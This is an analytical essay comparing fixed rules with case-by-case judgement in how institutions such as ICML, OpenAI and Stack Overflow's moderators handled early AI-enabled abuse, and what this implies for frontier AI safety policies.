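# Fixed rules or case-by-case judgement: how institutions met their first AI-enabled abuse, and what it means for frontier AI safety policies

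## What counts as a precommitted rule, what counts as discretion, and what does "holding up" mean?

When people first began to use large language models (LLMs, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) to cheat, spam or plan violence, the institutions that had to respond generally either applied rules they had already published or relied on people they trusted to judge each case. In March 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rejected 497 papers because reviewers connected with them had used LLMs after agreeing not to (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). In 2025, about a dozen employees at OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, discussed whether to alert Canadian police to a user who had described gun violence, and management decided against it, according to *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*,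 The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. That user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, and the province has since sued OpenAI (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

The two episodes differ in almost every way, including the stakes, and neither settles which approach is better. The choice now also matters because the companies that build the most capable AI models publish frontier safety policies, which set out how they will test for and limit severe risks from those models. These policies are largely promises about systems whose behaviour nobody can fully describe in advance. There is little evidence on whether such promises hold up, and some of it comes from forums, conferences, journals and the AI companies themselves, in the period when AI-enabled abuse first reached them.

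### The terms

Lawyers have long distinguished rules from standards. *How to Do Things with Standards* gives a speed limit as an example of a rule, and a norm requiring drivers to take reasonable care as an example of a standard. The norm is a standard because whoever applies it must judge what is "reasonable". *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes the two by timing, with lawmakers deciding what a rule requires before people act and a judge deciding what a standard requires afterwards.

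A precommitted rule is one that an institution publishes before the event, fixing what it will do if a stated condition occurs. A school district might announce in September that its buses will not run on any morning when the depot thermometer reads below −35°C at six o'clock. The reading is the trigger, the observable condition that activates the rule, so nobody at the depot has to judge whether it is too cold to run the buses.

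Discretion is the authority to decide a case on its merits, without a rule that dictates the outcome. A head teacher who looks at the road and then phones the parents is using discretion.

A broad standard falls between these. It is a norm in general words that someone must interpret each time, such as "buses do not run in dangerous weather". (It differs from a technical standard, which is a specification that engineers follow so that their products work together.) An institution can write down a broad standard beforehand, so it is easy to mistake for a precommitted rule. OpenAI had a threshold for going to the police, and a spokesperson said that the user's activity did not amount to a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". That wording existed in advance but did not decide the case, because two careful people can read the same chat logs and disagree about "imminent".

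A general conduct rule covers conduct regardless of the technology used. A school rule against handing in work that someone else wrote applies whether the writer was an older sibling, a paid essay writer or a chatbot, even if whoever drafted the rule was thinking only of siblings. ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations, forbids authors and reviewers to make false claims or fabricate data "whether or not" they use LLMs. Such a rule is attractive because it already exists when a new abuse appears. Its weakness is that someone still has to decide whether it covers the new case, such as whether a paragraph that a chatbot polished is "someone else's work". The rule can therefore leave a good deal of discretion that isn't obvious from its wording.

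An escape clause lets a named person depart from a rule under stated conditions, provided they accept a stated burden. The district's superintendent might be allowed to run the buses below −35°C if crews have cleared the route, but would have to send every parent a written explanation that day. Without that burden, this is ordinary discretion. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) describes a similar provision at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The company notes that it can lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold (a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger protection) without having those safeguards. The paper counts this as a relaxation of commitments, not an improvement in safety, and escape clauses in general have long raised the same suspicion.

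### Abuse by people and misbehaviour by models

A person commits AI-enabled abuse when they use an AI system to do something that the institution forbids, or would have forbidden had anyone thought of it. The person may be a chatbot user, a contributor to a website or a reviewer of papers. An institution's first encounter is the first case, or first wave of cases, of a given kind on which it had to act. Abuse in this sense does not require proof of harm. ICML's chairs acted because reviewers had broken a promise, and they expressly declined to judge the quality of the reviews or the intentions behind them.

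A model's own misbehaviour differs from misuse by a person because the system does something that neither its developer nor its user asked for. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development covers both in its definition of an AI incident, which is harm from the "development, use or malfunction" of AI systems (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*). It helps to separate them when studying rules, because a person can read a rule, agree to it, fear the penalty and appeal against it. When a model misbehaves, the company's remedies are to restrict, retrain or withdraw it. The company bears the cost of these remedies, and it also writes the rule and judges whether it was broken.

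Evidence from conferences and forums therefore applies only partly to frontier safety policies. It is relevant to whether institutions keep to their own rules when doing so hurts, but much less useful for judging whether a rule changes a model's behaviour. Some cases involve both the user's conduct and the model's behaviour, such as when an AI agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps) follows a user's careless instructions and does damage the user never intended.

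### Five choices inside every arrangement

Nearly all real arrangements mix precommitted rules with discretion. It helps to split each one into five choices: who writes the trigger, when they write it, who finds the facts, who picks the sanction, and who may override the result. An institution can fix some of these in advance and leave the rest open.

The two cases from the opening show how much rules and discretion mix. ICML's organisers announced their policy on 10 December 2025 in the post *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI's procedure is known mainly from a letter that O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, sent to a Canadian minister after the shooting.

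| Choice | ICML's ban on LLM use by some reviewers | OpenAI's decision on a police referral |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the trigger | The organisers, after surveying past reviewers | The company |
| When | Before reviewing began | Before the case, in general words |
| Who found the facts | Software flagged reviews; a person checked each flag | Software flagged the account; human reviewers examined it |
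| Who picked the sanction | The organisers, from penalties listed beforehand | Staff banned the account; management decided about the police |
| Who could override | The organisers, by declining to reject | Management |

The fact-finding is almost the same in both columns, with a machine checking first and then a person. The cases differ in how much the trigger left to interpretation, from very little in "Use of LLMs for reviewing is strictly prohibited" to a lot in "credible and imminent".

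Yet ICML's rule was less strict about penalties than its reputation suggests. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* warned that if reviewers who were also authors broke the LLM policy, all their submissions "might be desk rejected", or turned down without full peer review. The organisers had thus committed themselves to the prohibition but kept discretion over the penalty. OpenAI also had a written usage policy, and banned the account for violating it. Its discretion lay mainly in whether to call the police as well.

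Frontier safety policies also mix rules and discretion. According to *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies*, they contain firm commitments to withhold a model that lacks the required safeguards, and they name the bodies that decide. The paper criticises these arrangements for being internal to each company. A precise trigger constrains a company less when the people who wrote it also run the test and interpret the result.

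### Six yardsticks

An arrangement can hold up well by one measure and badly by another, so it is better to keep the measures separate.

Speed, meaning how long the institution took to act once it had evidence, is the easiest to measure, but the result depends on which action is timed. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge account more than seven months before the shooting, as CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reported. Measured by the ban, it acted quickly. The action now in dispute is the referral, which OpenAI considered at the time and did not make.

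An institution produces a false positive when it treats legitimate conduct as abuse, and a miss when it lets real abuse through. People notice false positives far more readily because wrongly accused reviewers complain, while undetected ones keep quiet. ICML's chairs could calculate their risk of false positives, but they could only concede that their method might miss all but the most careless copying.

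Consistency means treating like cases alike. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, showed that researchers can measure this, at least where decisions are plentiful. They studied annotators, the people or programs that pick the better of two chatbot answers and so steer a model's training, and defined discretion as the margin annotators have in deciding what "better" means. They measured how annotators ranked competing principles in two datasets of such choices, and found that annotators often went against those principles arbitrarily. They also acknowledge, by analogy with judges, that consistency is in tension with flexibility. A moderator who treats every case alike may be ignoring what makes one of them unusual. A first encounter seldom leaves enough recorded decisions for such statistics, so the best substitute is usually to compare a handful of similar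 cases by hand.

Whether people accept a rule that binds them shows in their compliance, appeals, resignations and protests. Occasionally an institution asks them beforehand, as ICML's organisers did when they surveyed past reviewers in November 2025. In the second of two surveys, about 40% strongly preferred a complete ban on LLMs and about 30% strongly preferred a permissive policy, so the conference adopted both policies and let people choose. Only 74 of the 500 reviewers approached had replied. The organisers also asked whether people would obey a ban they disliked, but advised taking the answers "with a giant grain of salt". A reviewer who accepts a rule in December may also feel differently about it in March, when a paper is rejected because of it.

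Resistance to self-interest is harder to observe, because it shows only when the right decision went against the institution's own interests. A conference that throws out reviewers' papers risks losing those reviewers halfway through the process. A company that reports users to the police may frighten off others, though it can also cite users' privacy in good faith as a reason not to report, as O'Leary's letter does. An arrangement resists self-interest if it made the institution more likely to take the right decision in such cases.

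Another measure is how long the arrangement lasted before someone rewrote it. In her letter of February 2026, O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible some months earlier, and that under the new version it would refer the account it had banned in June 2025. ICML's near-total ban of 2025 lasted one conference before the two-policy system replaced it. This measure is ambiguous, because a quick rewrite may mean that the first version failed or that the institution learns fast, and a long wait may only mean that nobody checked.

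### Limits of the comparison

The cases are few, and the famous ones are over-represented. Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a public incident database as a funnel. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI as its source, record it and report it, and the report then has to reach the database and fall within its scope. The biases multiply from stage to stage, favouring acute, dramatic and novel harm to English-speaking victims who can make themselves heard. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) notes the same tilt towards large, English-speaking AI companies. Quiet breaches mostly never reach the database. People who use generative AI without permission at a university or at work have reason to conceal it, as *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) points out, so reports can be rare where the practice is common. Conferences and journals have to deal with this same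 kind of concealed abuse.

Records of what institutions did in response are even scarcer. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed 962 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection drawn mainly from news stories. Only 48 of them, about 5%, carried a tag for a public response. Relying on public records probably skews the comparison against discretion, because a moderator can judge a case well without anyone reporting it, while a conference that enforces a rule on hundreds of people at once publishes an announcement with figures.

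Counts of abuse mislead for a related reason. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) observes that companies that invest more in detection find more violations, and that their criteria may change over time. ICML found forbidden LLM use in about 1% of its reviews because it checked for it, and a conference that didn't check could report less abuse.

Nobody randomly assigned these institutions to rules or judgement. ICML's strict policy applied only to reviewers who had asked for it or had said that either policy would do, and Agarwal and colleagues expected less conflict for that reason. Any sign that reviewers accepted the ban therefore partly reflects who was under it. Comparisons between institutions have the same problem. Kaplow argues that rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so an institution that expects many similar cases has a reason to write a rule.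 But those cases may also be the easiest to handle well by any method. Institutions that chose rules also differ from those that chose judgement in size, legal exposure, the quality of their detection tools and the chance to learn from someone else's earlier mistake.

Hindsight also distorts how we judge such decisions. O'Leary maintains that OpenAI could see no credible and imminent planning in June 2025. Whether its staff judged badly depends partly on how many other users had written similar things and hurt nobody, and we cannot learn that number from a single shooting.

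## What do theories of rules and discretion predict for a first encounter?

The main theories of rules and discretion are decades older than chatbots. Most come from law or monetary economics, where scholars asked how much freedom to give a judge or a central bank. The theories also yield predictions about forum moderators and AI companies, but each rests on an assumption that may fail when an institution meets a kind of abuse for the first time.

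### How many cases justify writing a rule

Kaplow argues that the choice between rules and broad standards depends largely on how often cases arise, because rules take more work to write and standards take more work to apply. A judge has to apply a standard anew in each case, and so does anyone who wants to know beforehand whether they may go ahead. But writing a rule for something that happens once in a decade is mostly wasted effort.

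Let R and S be the costs of writing a rule and a broad standard, and r and s the costs of applying each of them once. After n cases the rule has cost R + rn and the standard S + sn. The two totals are equal when

n = (R − S) / (s − r)

A forum's moderators might need 200 hours to draft a precise rule on chatbot-written posts, mostly because they disagree about exceptions, but only 20 hours to agree on one sentence against "disruptive" posts. Each case would then take half an hour to decide under the rule and 3 hours under the sentence. The break-even point is (200 − 20) / (3 − 0.5), or 72 cases, where either approach takes 236 hours in total. The moderators should write the rule if they expect more cases than that, and rely on judgement if they expect fewer.

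That comparison leaves out mistakes, which may matter more than drafting time when a case is new. Suppose each wrong decision takes 10 hours of appeals and repair, and in new cases the rule is wrong 30% of the time and judgement 10%. All these numbers are invented, and the error term is added here for illustration. Mistakes then add an average of 3 hours per case under the rule and 1 hour under judgement. The rule's advantage shrinks from 2.5 hours per case to half an hour, and the break-even point rises to 360 cases.

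| How often the rule errs | Hours per case under the rule | Hours per case under judgement | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 | 4 | 72 cases |
| 20% | 2.5 | 4 | 120 cases |
| 30% | 3.5 | 4 | 360 cases |
| 35% | 4 | 4 | never |

At 35% the rule never catches up, because its extra mistakes exactly offset what it saves. So a small change in a number that nobody knows beforehand can reverse the answer.

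Kaplow separates when to decide from how much detail to include. Critics often complain that rules catch harmless conduct and miss harmful conduct. This is partly a problem with simple rules, and more detailed ones might avoid it. In a first encounter, though, drafters mostly can't add the right exceptions because they don't yet know what they are. In Kaplow's model, drafters can gain this knowledge through more effort, but here they may not be able to.

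Nobody knows n in advance, either. Moderators looking at their first ten chatbot-written posts can't tell whether fifty more will follow or fifty thousand. That is a reason to start with judgement, since the forum can still write a rule later and will have real cases to base it on. If it drafts a rule at once and few more posts follow, it can't recover the 200 hours it spent.

The formula also adds up hours as if they were always available when needed. Five volunteers who each give ten hours a week can judge about 16 cases a week at 3 hours each, or apply a rule to 100. If 60 cases arrive every week, the backlog under judgement grows by more than 40 a week, even if judgement has the better long-run total.

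### Why a well-meaning decider backs down

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives a reason for rules other than saving effort. It describes a government that would prefer nobody to build houses on a flood plain but would think dams and levees worth paying for once houses stood there. If builders believed that the government would not protect them, they would build elsewhere. But they can see that a sensible government will protect the houses once they exist, so they build, and army engineers put up the dams. A law against building on the plain would have avoided the expense.

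Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The best policy to announce may no longer be the best one to carry out once people have acted on what they expected. Patents are another of the paper's examples. Once an invention exists, the public gains if everyone may copy it, but if a government cancelled patents for that reason, there would soon be fewer new inventions.

The paper's main application is inflation. Let u be unemployment, U its natural rate, π inflation and e the inflation that people expect. In the model,

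u = U + λ(e − π)

where λ is a positive constant. Unemployment falls below its natural rate only if inflation is higher than people expected. If they expect stable prices, a central bank can create some jobs with a little surprise inflation, and it will be tempted to. But people understand the temptation and raise their expectations until a further surprise is no longer worth it to the bank. At that point e equals π and unemployment is back at U. The country has more inflation and no more jobs than if the bank had been unable to choose.

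A policymaker who chooses afresh each time takes everyone's earlier decisions as given, and so ignores how those decisions depended on what people expected the policymaker to choose. Kydland and Prescott stress that this fault doesn't come from policymakers being "stupid or evil", or even shortsighted.

A conference that threatens to reject papers by reviewers who secretly use chatbots is in a similar position. The threat is useful while reviewers are deciding how to write their reviews. By the time the organisers catch someone, the review has been written, and rejecting a good paper seems to do only harm. If the organisers chose the penalty at that point, they might well settle for a warning, and reviewers who expected this would have less reason to obey. An AI company that has promised to withhold a dangerous model faces the same difficulty with more money at stake, because it has already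 paid to train the model by the time it learns that the model is dangerous.

Their remedy is a rule simple enough that everyone notices when it is broken, with a slow procedure for changing it. For example, they suggest that Congress legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years. They would allow faster changes in emergencies, but that exception is a problem here because almost any first encounter can look like an emergency to the people in charge.

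The argument holds only if people anticipate what the institution will do. Kydland and Prescott say that choosing afresh does no harm if later policy has no effect on earlier behaviour, and they contrast economic planning with a "game against nature". The first people to paste chatbot answers into a forum may never have wondered how moderators would respond, and a threat they hadn't heard of couldn't have deterred them. It is even less clear that a model anticipates its developer's safety policy in any relevant sense. The developer's staff, customers and competitors certainly do, so when a model misbehaves, the theory applies mainly to them.

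Ignorance does not necessarily favour discretion. The paper also advises steady policies, such as constant tax rates, until economists have a tested theory of the business cycle, because active intervention may do harm. Orphanides (1999) used a model without the usual built-in conflict between stable prices and full employment, and found that when discretion brings useful flexibility, a rule is still best, but only under certain circumstances.

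### What the decider knows and others don't

Moderators and company staff often know things that outsiders don't. OpenAI's reviewers, for example, had read the Tumbler Ridge user's chats, and the police had not. *The Optimal Degree of Discretion in Monetary Policy* (Athey, Atkeson and Kehoe, 2003) studies this situation for a central bank that observes the state of the economy but cannot prove to anyone what it has seen. Tight limits prevent the bank from claiming month after month that conditions justify a stimulus, but also from responding when they really do.

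For a broad class of economies, the best arrangement is a cap on inflation, with the bank free to choose any rate up to the cap. This is simpler than an earlier economist had conjectured, which was that the bank's freedom would depend on its whole record of past claims. As the temptation to inflate grows, the best cap falls, until it binds in every situation and the bank has no discretion left.

The paper's worked example shows how the temptation and the private knowledge trade off. Society's loss in each period is half the sum of two squares, one for unemployment and one for the gap between actual inflation and the rate that current conditions call for. Only the bank sees that ideal rate, which averages zero and has variance V, a measure of how much there is to know. The natural rate of unemployment, U, measures the temptation. A short calculation gives the average loss in the two extreme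 arrangements:

- Inflation fixed at zero: (U² + V) / 2
- Complete discretion: U² + V/4

Discretion does better than the fixed rule only if V is greater than 2U². For example, when U and V are both 1, the loss is 1 under the fixed rule and 1.25 under discretion. If V rises to 4 and U stays at 1, the loss is 2.5 under the fixed rule and 2 under discretion.

A company could apply the idea by publishing a minimum level of safeguards and letting its staff do more. Whether the result carries over is doubtful, because Athey and colleagues assume that the central bank is trying to maximise society's welfare, whereas an AI company also has to consider its shareholders and competitors. Anyone can also check the inflation rate to see whether the bank has broken its cap, but outsiders usually depend on the company for the test results that would show whether a safeguard was adequate.

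In a first encounter, the decision-maker may also have little private knowledge to use. Kehoe argues in the Minneapolis Fed's *The Veil of Discretion* that if the Federal Reserve has no special knowledge, society can simply tell it what to do. That makes sense for a central bank, whose problem economists have studied for decades. When moderators first meet a new kind of abuse, they may know no more than their users, but everyone else may also know too little to write them a good instruction.

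### Paying to break a rule

In practice, Kehoe would have the Fed announce numerical targets and explain to Congress in detail whenever it misses them by more than a set amount. This is close to an escape clause, and having to explain discourages the Fed from using it.

Monetary economists have shown how such a clause can work even if nobody ever uses it. A government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, and keeps the power to dismiss the banker, though using it would do the government some political damage. In ordinary times dismissal isn't worth that damage, so the banker can stay strict. In a severe crisis it would be worth it, and the banker, who knows this, relaxes policy before the government has to act. If dismissal would do almost no damage, the government can interfere whenever it likes, and if the damage would be enormous, the banker can stay strict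 even through a catastrophe.

Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter*, asks what deters governments from departing from an institution's rules, given that they can abolish the institutions they create. Her answer is that an audience can see a departure and punish it. If a central bank has a 2% inflation target, everyone would want it to miss the target in a war or a bank run, and in what she calls "much besides". But "much besides" could come to include helping the government win an election.

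An escape clause works best when its audience notices that a rule has been broken and can judge whether the breach was justified, but such an audience may not exist. When a government devalues its currency, voters in a small trading country notice at once and may punish it at the next election, but they are poor at telling a justified devaluation from an opportunistic one. Hardly any voters know that the central bank has a target for the money supply. The few specialists who follow it can recognise a good reason for missing the target.

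Lohmann argues that the only foreseeable thing is that unforeseen contingencies will occur, and that designers should build institutions to correct themselves or break down when appropriate. But her mechanism is weak in a first encounter, because it needs onlookers who can judge whether a surprise justified the departure, and they are as new to the problem as the institution is. Anthropic's provision for lowering its safeguards if a competitor passes a capability threshold without such safeguards is a hard case, because outsiders would have to know what the competitor's model can do and what safeguards it has in order to punish a bad use of the provision.

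Expectations can also make an escape clause more likely to be used. If traders expect a currency to be devalued, they sell it, which makes the exchange rate more expensive to defend and a devaluation more likely. Similarly, AI companies that expect each other to invoke their escape clauses have a reason to invoke their own first.

### Words that run out

All these models assume that people can tell whether a rule applies. The British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that sometimes they can't, because general words have an "open texture", meaning they are clear in familiar cases and uncertain at the edges. In his example, a rule against vehicles in a park plainly keeps out cars, but it is unclear whether it keeps out a child's electric toy car. The drafters never considered whether the quiet of the park matters more than the child's fun, so someone has to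 make that choice when the toy car turns up. More careful drafting would only change which cases are uncertain, since nobody can foresee every combination of facts or decide in advance what the rule's purpose requires in each.

Hart didn't think this made rules useless, since most cases are easy. The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller, answering an earlier version of the argument in 1958, thought that even the easy cases depend on the rule's purpose. If veterans want to mount a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial, the truck is certainly a vehicle, but the drafters were hardly worried about memorials. On Fuller's view, a rule can give the wrong result in cases its words clearly cover as well as in borderline ones.

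A ban on "AI-generated text" clearly covers a post that a chatbot wrote from a one-line request, but it is much less clear whether it covers one that the author dictated to speech-recognition software, or wrote in Portuguese and had a chatbot translate. Hart is confident in rules because he assumes that familiar cases far outnumber doubtful ones like these. With AI, that may not stay true for long, because once ordinary word processors include a chatbot, a large share of everyday writing will be doubtful too.

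Hart was also thinking mainly of courts, where the judge who fills a gap in the rules usually has no stake in the outcome, whereas a company interpreting its own safety policy does. The dispute over whether governments should regulate frontier AI by principles or by detailed rules is partly about who gets to fill such gaps.

### Four predictions

If Hart is right, narrow rules applied to novel cases will catch some conduct that nobody minds and miss abuse that takes a form the drafters didn't foresee. The prediction fails if institutions with narrow rules made no more mistakes in their first cases than institutions that relied on judgement. Missed abuse is hard to count, so most of the evidence will concern false positives.

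Discretion should break down when cases arrive faster than people can think about them. Signs of this would include a growing backlog, different outcomes for similar cases, and moderators settling on a shortcut that works as an unwritten rule. An institution that judged hundreds of cases individually, quickly and consistently would be evidence against this prediction. Reliable detection software could make that possible by cutting the time each judgement takes, so it matters what tools the moderators had.

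The theories also suggest that people with discretion tend to decide in their own interest. Time inconsistency alone doesn't predict this, because the policymaker in Kydland and Prescott means well and still backs down. Lohmann adds a selfish motive by describing governments that expand the money supply before elections. The direction of an institution's mistakes would reveal such a motive. Honest mistakes should be sometimes too harsh and sometimes too lenient, while self-interested ones should cluster where they save the institution money, work or embarrassment. OpenAI's decision not to call the police fits the self-interested pattern, but it could also have been an honest misjudgement, and one case isn't enough to distinguish the two.

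General conduct rules should last longer than rules that name a tool. A ban on unapproved bots can cover software released years later, while a ban on ChatGPT needs rewriting as soon as people switch to Claude. But the words of a general rule can stay the same while moderators come to read them quite differently, so a rule's survival doesn't prove that it worked. Testing that requires comparing decisions as well as text. General rules may also make evasion harder to spot. Outsiders can easily see that a forum is ignoring its ban on ChatGPT, but they may not notice when it decides that a new program doesn't count as a bot.

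## How did Stack Overflow and Reddit moderators handle their first cases?

OpenAI released ChatGPT on Wednesday 30 November 2022, and by the following Monday Stack Overflow had banned it. Stack Overflow is a site where programmers answer each other's questions and vote on the answers. The volunteer moderators who were around that weekend wrote the ban, Stack Overflow's *Temporary policy* (2022), after consulting the company that owns the site. They later explained in Stack Overflow's *Policy* that they called it temporary because they didn't think they had the right to impose a permanent policy, but they thought the site needed some policy to keep functioning while everyone else discussed the matter.

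The moderators' problem was volume. People were posting thousands of chatbot answers that looked good but were often wrong, and finding the mistakes took a careful read by someone who knew the subject. Case-by-case judgement should break down in these conditions, and the moderators responded with a rule based only on whether a chatbot had written the answer, regardless of whether it was correct. They would act against users even if the posts "would otherwise be acceptable".

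Asking whether ChatGPT wrote an answer was quicker than asking whether the answer was correct, but it was harder to settle, because programmers can check code by running it and can't check authorship that way. The moderators published no test of authorship, and the penalties applied to anyone they believed had used ChatGPT. A Help Center page also let them suspend people for up to 30 days, at their discretion and without warning. A former employee who reproduced that page in *Why I'm signing the Stack Overflow strike letter* thought it "remarkably well crafted", but noted that such suspensions were outside the norm. So the rule about conduct was fixed in advance, but the moderators had wide discretion over evidence and penalties.

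The company supported this at first. It let each of the 173 question-and-answer sites in its Stack Exchange network decide whether to allow AI-generated posts. On sites that allowed them, users still had to say where the text came from.

### The instruction of May 2023

On 29 May 2023, the company took back most of the moderators' discretion in a private message, which Stack Exchange (2023) made public two months later. The company told moderators to stop using AI-text detectors (software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text) and, in general, to stop suspending people for AI-generated content. It would accept only an author's voluntary admission as evidence, though it counted obvious leftovers from copying, such as a mention of ChatGPT's knowledge cutoff date, as a kind of admission. It also ended the 30-day suspensions.

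Stack Overflow's staff had tested AI-text detectors on posts from before ChatGPT's release, so practically every positive result had to be false. The detectors flagged 32% of these posts, plus or minus 6 percentage points. Requiring several detectors to agree cut the figure to about 12%, which the company still considered too high.

Staff also compared suspensions with participation by country. Pakistan had 3.6 times as many suspensions for chatbot use as its participation would predict, while the United States had 0.6 times as many. The company blamed the detectors, citing research in which detectors misclassified between 45% and 80% of writing by non-native English speakers. One commenter objected that people in some countries might use ChatGPT more. Both explanations fit the figures, and moderators couldn't investigate because only the company could link accounts to countries in bulk.

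Moderators could still suspend someone for posting many poor answers, whether or not AI had written them. This general conduct rule has some appeal when nobody can prove authorship. But it meant moderators again had to judge the quality of answers, which was the work they had written the ban to avoid.

### How many suspensions were wrong?

Philippe Beaudette, the company's vice president of community, told reporters that the detectors had an "alarmingly high rate of false positives" and had led to "unnecessary suspensions". Mad Scientist replied in *Dear SE, please stop disparaging the moderators in the press* that moderators decided by manual analysis, even if a detector sometimes played a part. The post also accused the company of changing its story, since it had told moderators only that it couldn't be sure the suspensions were correct. Another moderator, Zoe, told DevClass that they relied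 mostly on patterns of user behaviour and other techniques because detectors were unreliable.

How many innocent people a detector flags depends heavily on how moderators use it. According to Philippe Beaudette's *GPT on the platform*, which set out company data, users were posting about 700 chatbot answers a week in early 2023, or 2.5% of all answers, which implies about 27,300 human ones. One detector the company tested wrongly flagged 18% of human answers at a middling setting. If moderators had run it on every answer, it would have produced about 4,900 false alarms a week and at most 700 correct flags, so at least seven in eight flags would have been wrong.

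Suppose instead, with invented numbers, that they used it only on 100 answers that already looked suspicious, that chatbots wrote 50 of them, and that it caught 40 of those 50. It would also flag 9 of the 50 human answers, so 9 of its 49 flags would be wrong. That error rate is much lower, but still far above the one in fifty that the company wanted before it would discuss relying on any detection method. Moderators who then looked for further evidence would have made fewer mistakes, but nobody knows how many.

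Beaudette also tried to infer the moderators' mistakes from overall figures. Before moderators could suspend people for a first offence of this kind, about 0.4% of users who posted three or more answers in a week were suspended within three weeks. Afterwards, 6.6% were. If all the extra suspensions were justified, the site should have been receiving at least 330 chatbot answers a week, but the company estimated only 70 to 100.

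That estimate depended on saved drafts. The site saves a draft whenever somebody pauses while typing, so an answer pasted from ChatGPT usually leaves few drafts. A user called kaya3 pointed out that people who had learned to edit pasted text to avoid getting caught would leave more drafts and so not be counted. The company had compared its measure with others only early on, when chatbot answers were at their peak and users had had less time to learn to edit them.

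The two also disagreed about why frequent answerers were leaving. Beaudette doubted that they were running out of questions, because the number of questions per frequent answerer had gone up. kaya3 argued that this number can rise even when a shortage of questions is driving people away. In kaya3's example, a site gets 100 questions a day, and 50 occasional answerers answer one each while 10 frequent answerers answer five each. If questions fall to 60 a day, and 15 of the occasional answerers and 5 of the frequent ones leave, every question still gets answered, but there are now 12 questions per frequent answerer instead of 10.

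The outcomes of appeals are harder for the moderators to explain. Staff often couldn't confirm that a suspension for chatbot use was justified, which almost never happened with other offences. But the company's internal guidance had discouraged staff from asking moderators to explain their decisions, so some of these suspensions may have had good reasons that staff never heard. Philippe Beaudette conceded that the company could not list any cases where it knew a moderator was wrong, since that would require a reliable way to tell whether a chatbot had written a post. For the same reason, the moderators couldn't prove that their decisions were accurate.

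### The strike and the settlement

On 5 June 2023, moderators and users announced a strike in an open letter. Zoe counted 15 of Stack Overflow's 24 active moderators among the strikers. The volunteers who ran the network's spam detector switched it off. By 9 June, over 100 of the network's 538 official moderators had signed the letter, according to IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023). The signatories objected to the restriction, the lack of consultation, and a public version of the policy that differed from the private one.

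*AI Didn't Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025) draws on 2,070 public messages about the dispute and interviews with 14 users, moderators and former staff. It concludes that the AI policy set off the strike, but that the strike's causes went back years, notably to 2019, when the company removed a well-known moderator without warning. One former moderator thought that the same AI problem in 2015 wouldn't have caused a strike. The researchers found some interviewees through a chat server that strikers had set up, and began interviewing a year after the strike, so they may have heard more from people with lasting grievances. But the public messages, which date from the strike onwards, contain the same complaints.

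The two sides reached a settlement on 2 August. Moderators could again remove AI-generated posts and suspend users, based on one strong indicator of chatbot use or several weak ones. They would normally begin with a warning. In the interim policy that followed, Stack Exchange required moderators to be able to name their indicators if staff asked. The list of indicators stayed secret at the moderators' request, because anyone who knew them could avoid them. That makes sense, but it also means a user can't tell beforehand what will look suspicious, or argue afterwards that an indicator is a bad one.

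The company also agreed to give moderators at least seven business days to comment on any binding network-wide policy, and not to order them to act against users unless a public policy supports the order. Beaudette apologised to moderators who had read the May instruction as an accusation of racism.

There is better evidence that the company stopped trusting its moderators than that their discretion failed. The company never showed that their decisions were mostly wrong, or even how often they were wrong, and after the strike it gave much of their discretion back. But that doesn't prove they had used it well. The moderators were like the central bank described by Athey and colleagues, which may know something it can't prove to anyone. Such an arrangement depends entirely on trust, and here trust had been declining since 2019. Requiring moderators to explain their decisions to staff in private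 is a sensible remedy, and the company could have tried it in May 2023 instead of forbidding nearly all such suspensions.

The ban remained in force after the dispute. The July 2026 version covers all generative AI, including using a chatbot to reword one's own answer, but the penalties are milder than in 2022. According to Stack Overflow's *What is this site's policy on content generated by generative artificial intelligence*, moderators will probably delete such posts and may warn users, or suspend them for repeated infractions.

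### Did the ban improve the site?

*Unraveling the Impact*, a study in the journal *Information Systems Research*, compared Stack Overflow with a control, the Reddit programming forum AskProgramming. It used difference-in-differences, which here means subtracting the change on AskProgramming from the change on Stack Overflow. For example, if the average answer grew from 100 to 120 words on Stack Overflow and from 80 to 90 on AskProgramming, the estimated effect of the ban would be 20 minus 10, or 10 extra words.

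After the ban, answers on Stack Overflow became longer, more complex and more positive in tone than those on AskProgramming, and they received more upvotes. The language of questions didn't noticeably change. But people posted fewer questions and answers, and the study found signs of a drop in first-time contributors.

The researchers checked their results against Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, a second change in people's access to the tool. They also ran an experiment in which 440 participants responded to a hypothetical scenario. Participants made more effort to show their own knowledge when the scenario restricted AI-generated content. This suggests that the site's ban improved answers partly by changing how people wrote, not only by removing bad answers. Upvotes are a weak measure of quality here, though, because the moderators' original complaint was that readers couldn't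 easily see when a chatbot's answer was wrong.

The fall in activity is harder to attribute to the ban, which began five days after ChatGPT's release. The comparison with Reddit removes ChatGPT's effect only if ChatGPT drew people away from both forums equally. Stack Overflow specialised in short technical questions with definite answers, so it may well have lost more people to a chatbot that could answer them instantly. Soon after ChatGPT's release, the site also raised the wait between new users' first posts from 3 minutes to 30, which could have discouraged newcomers regardless of the ban.

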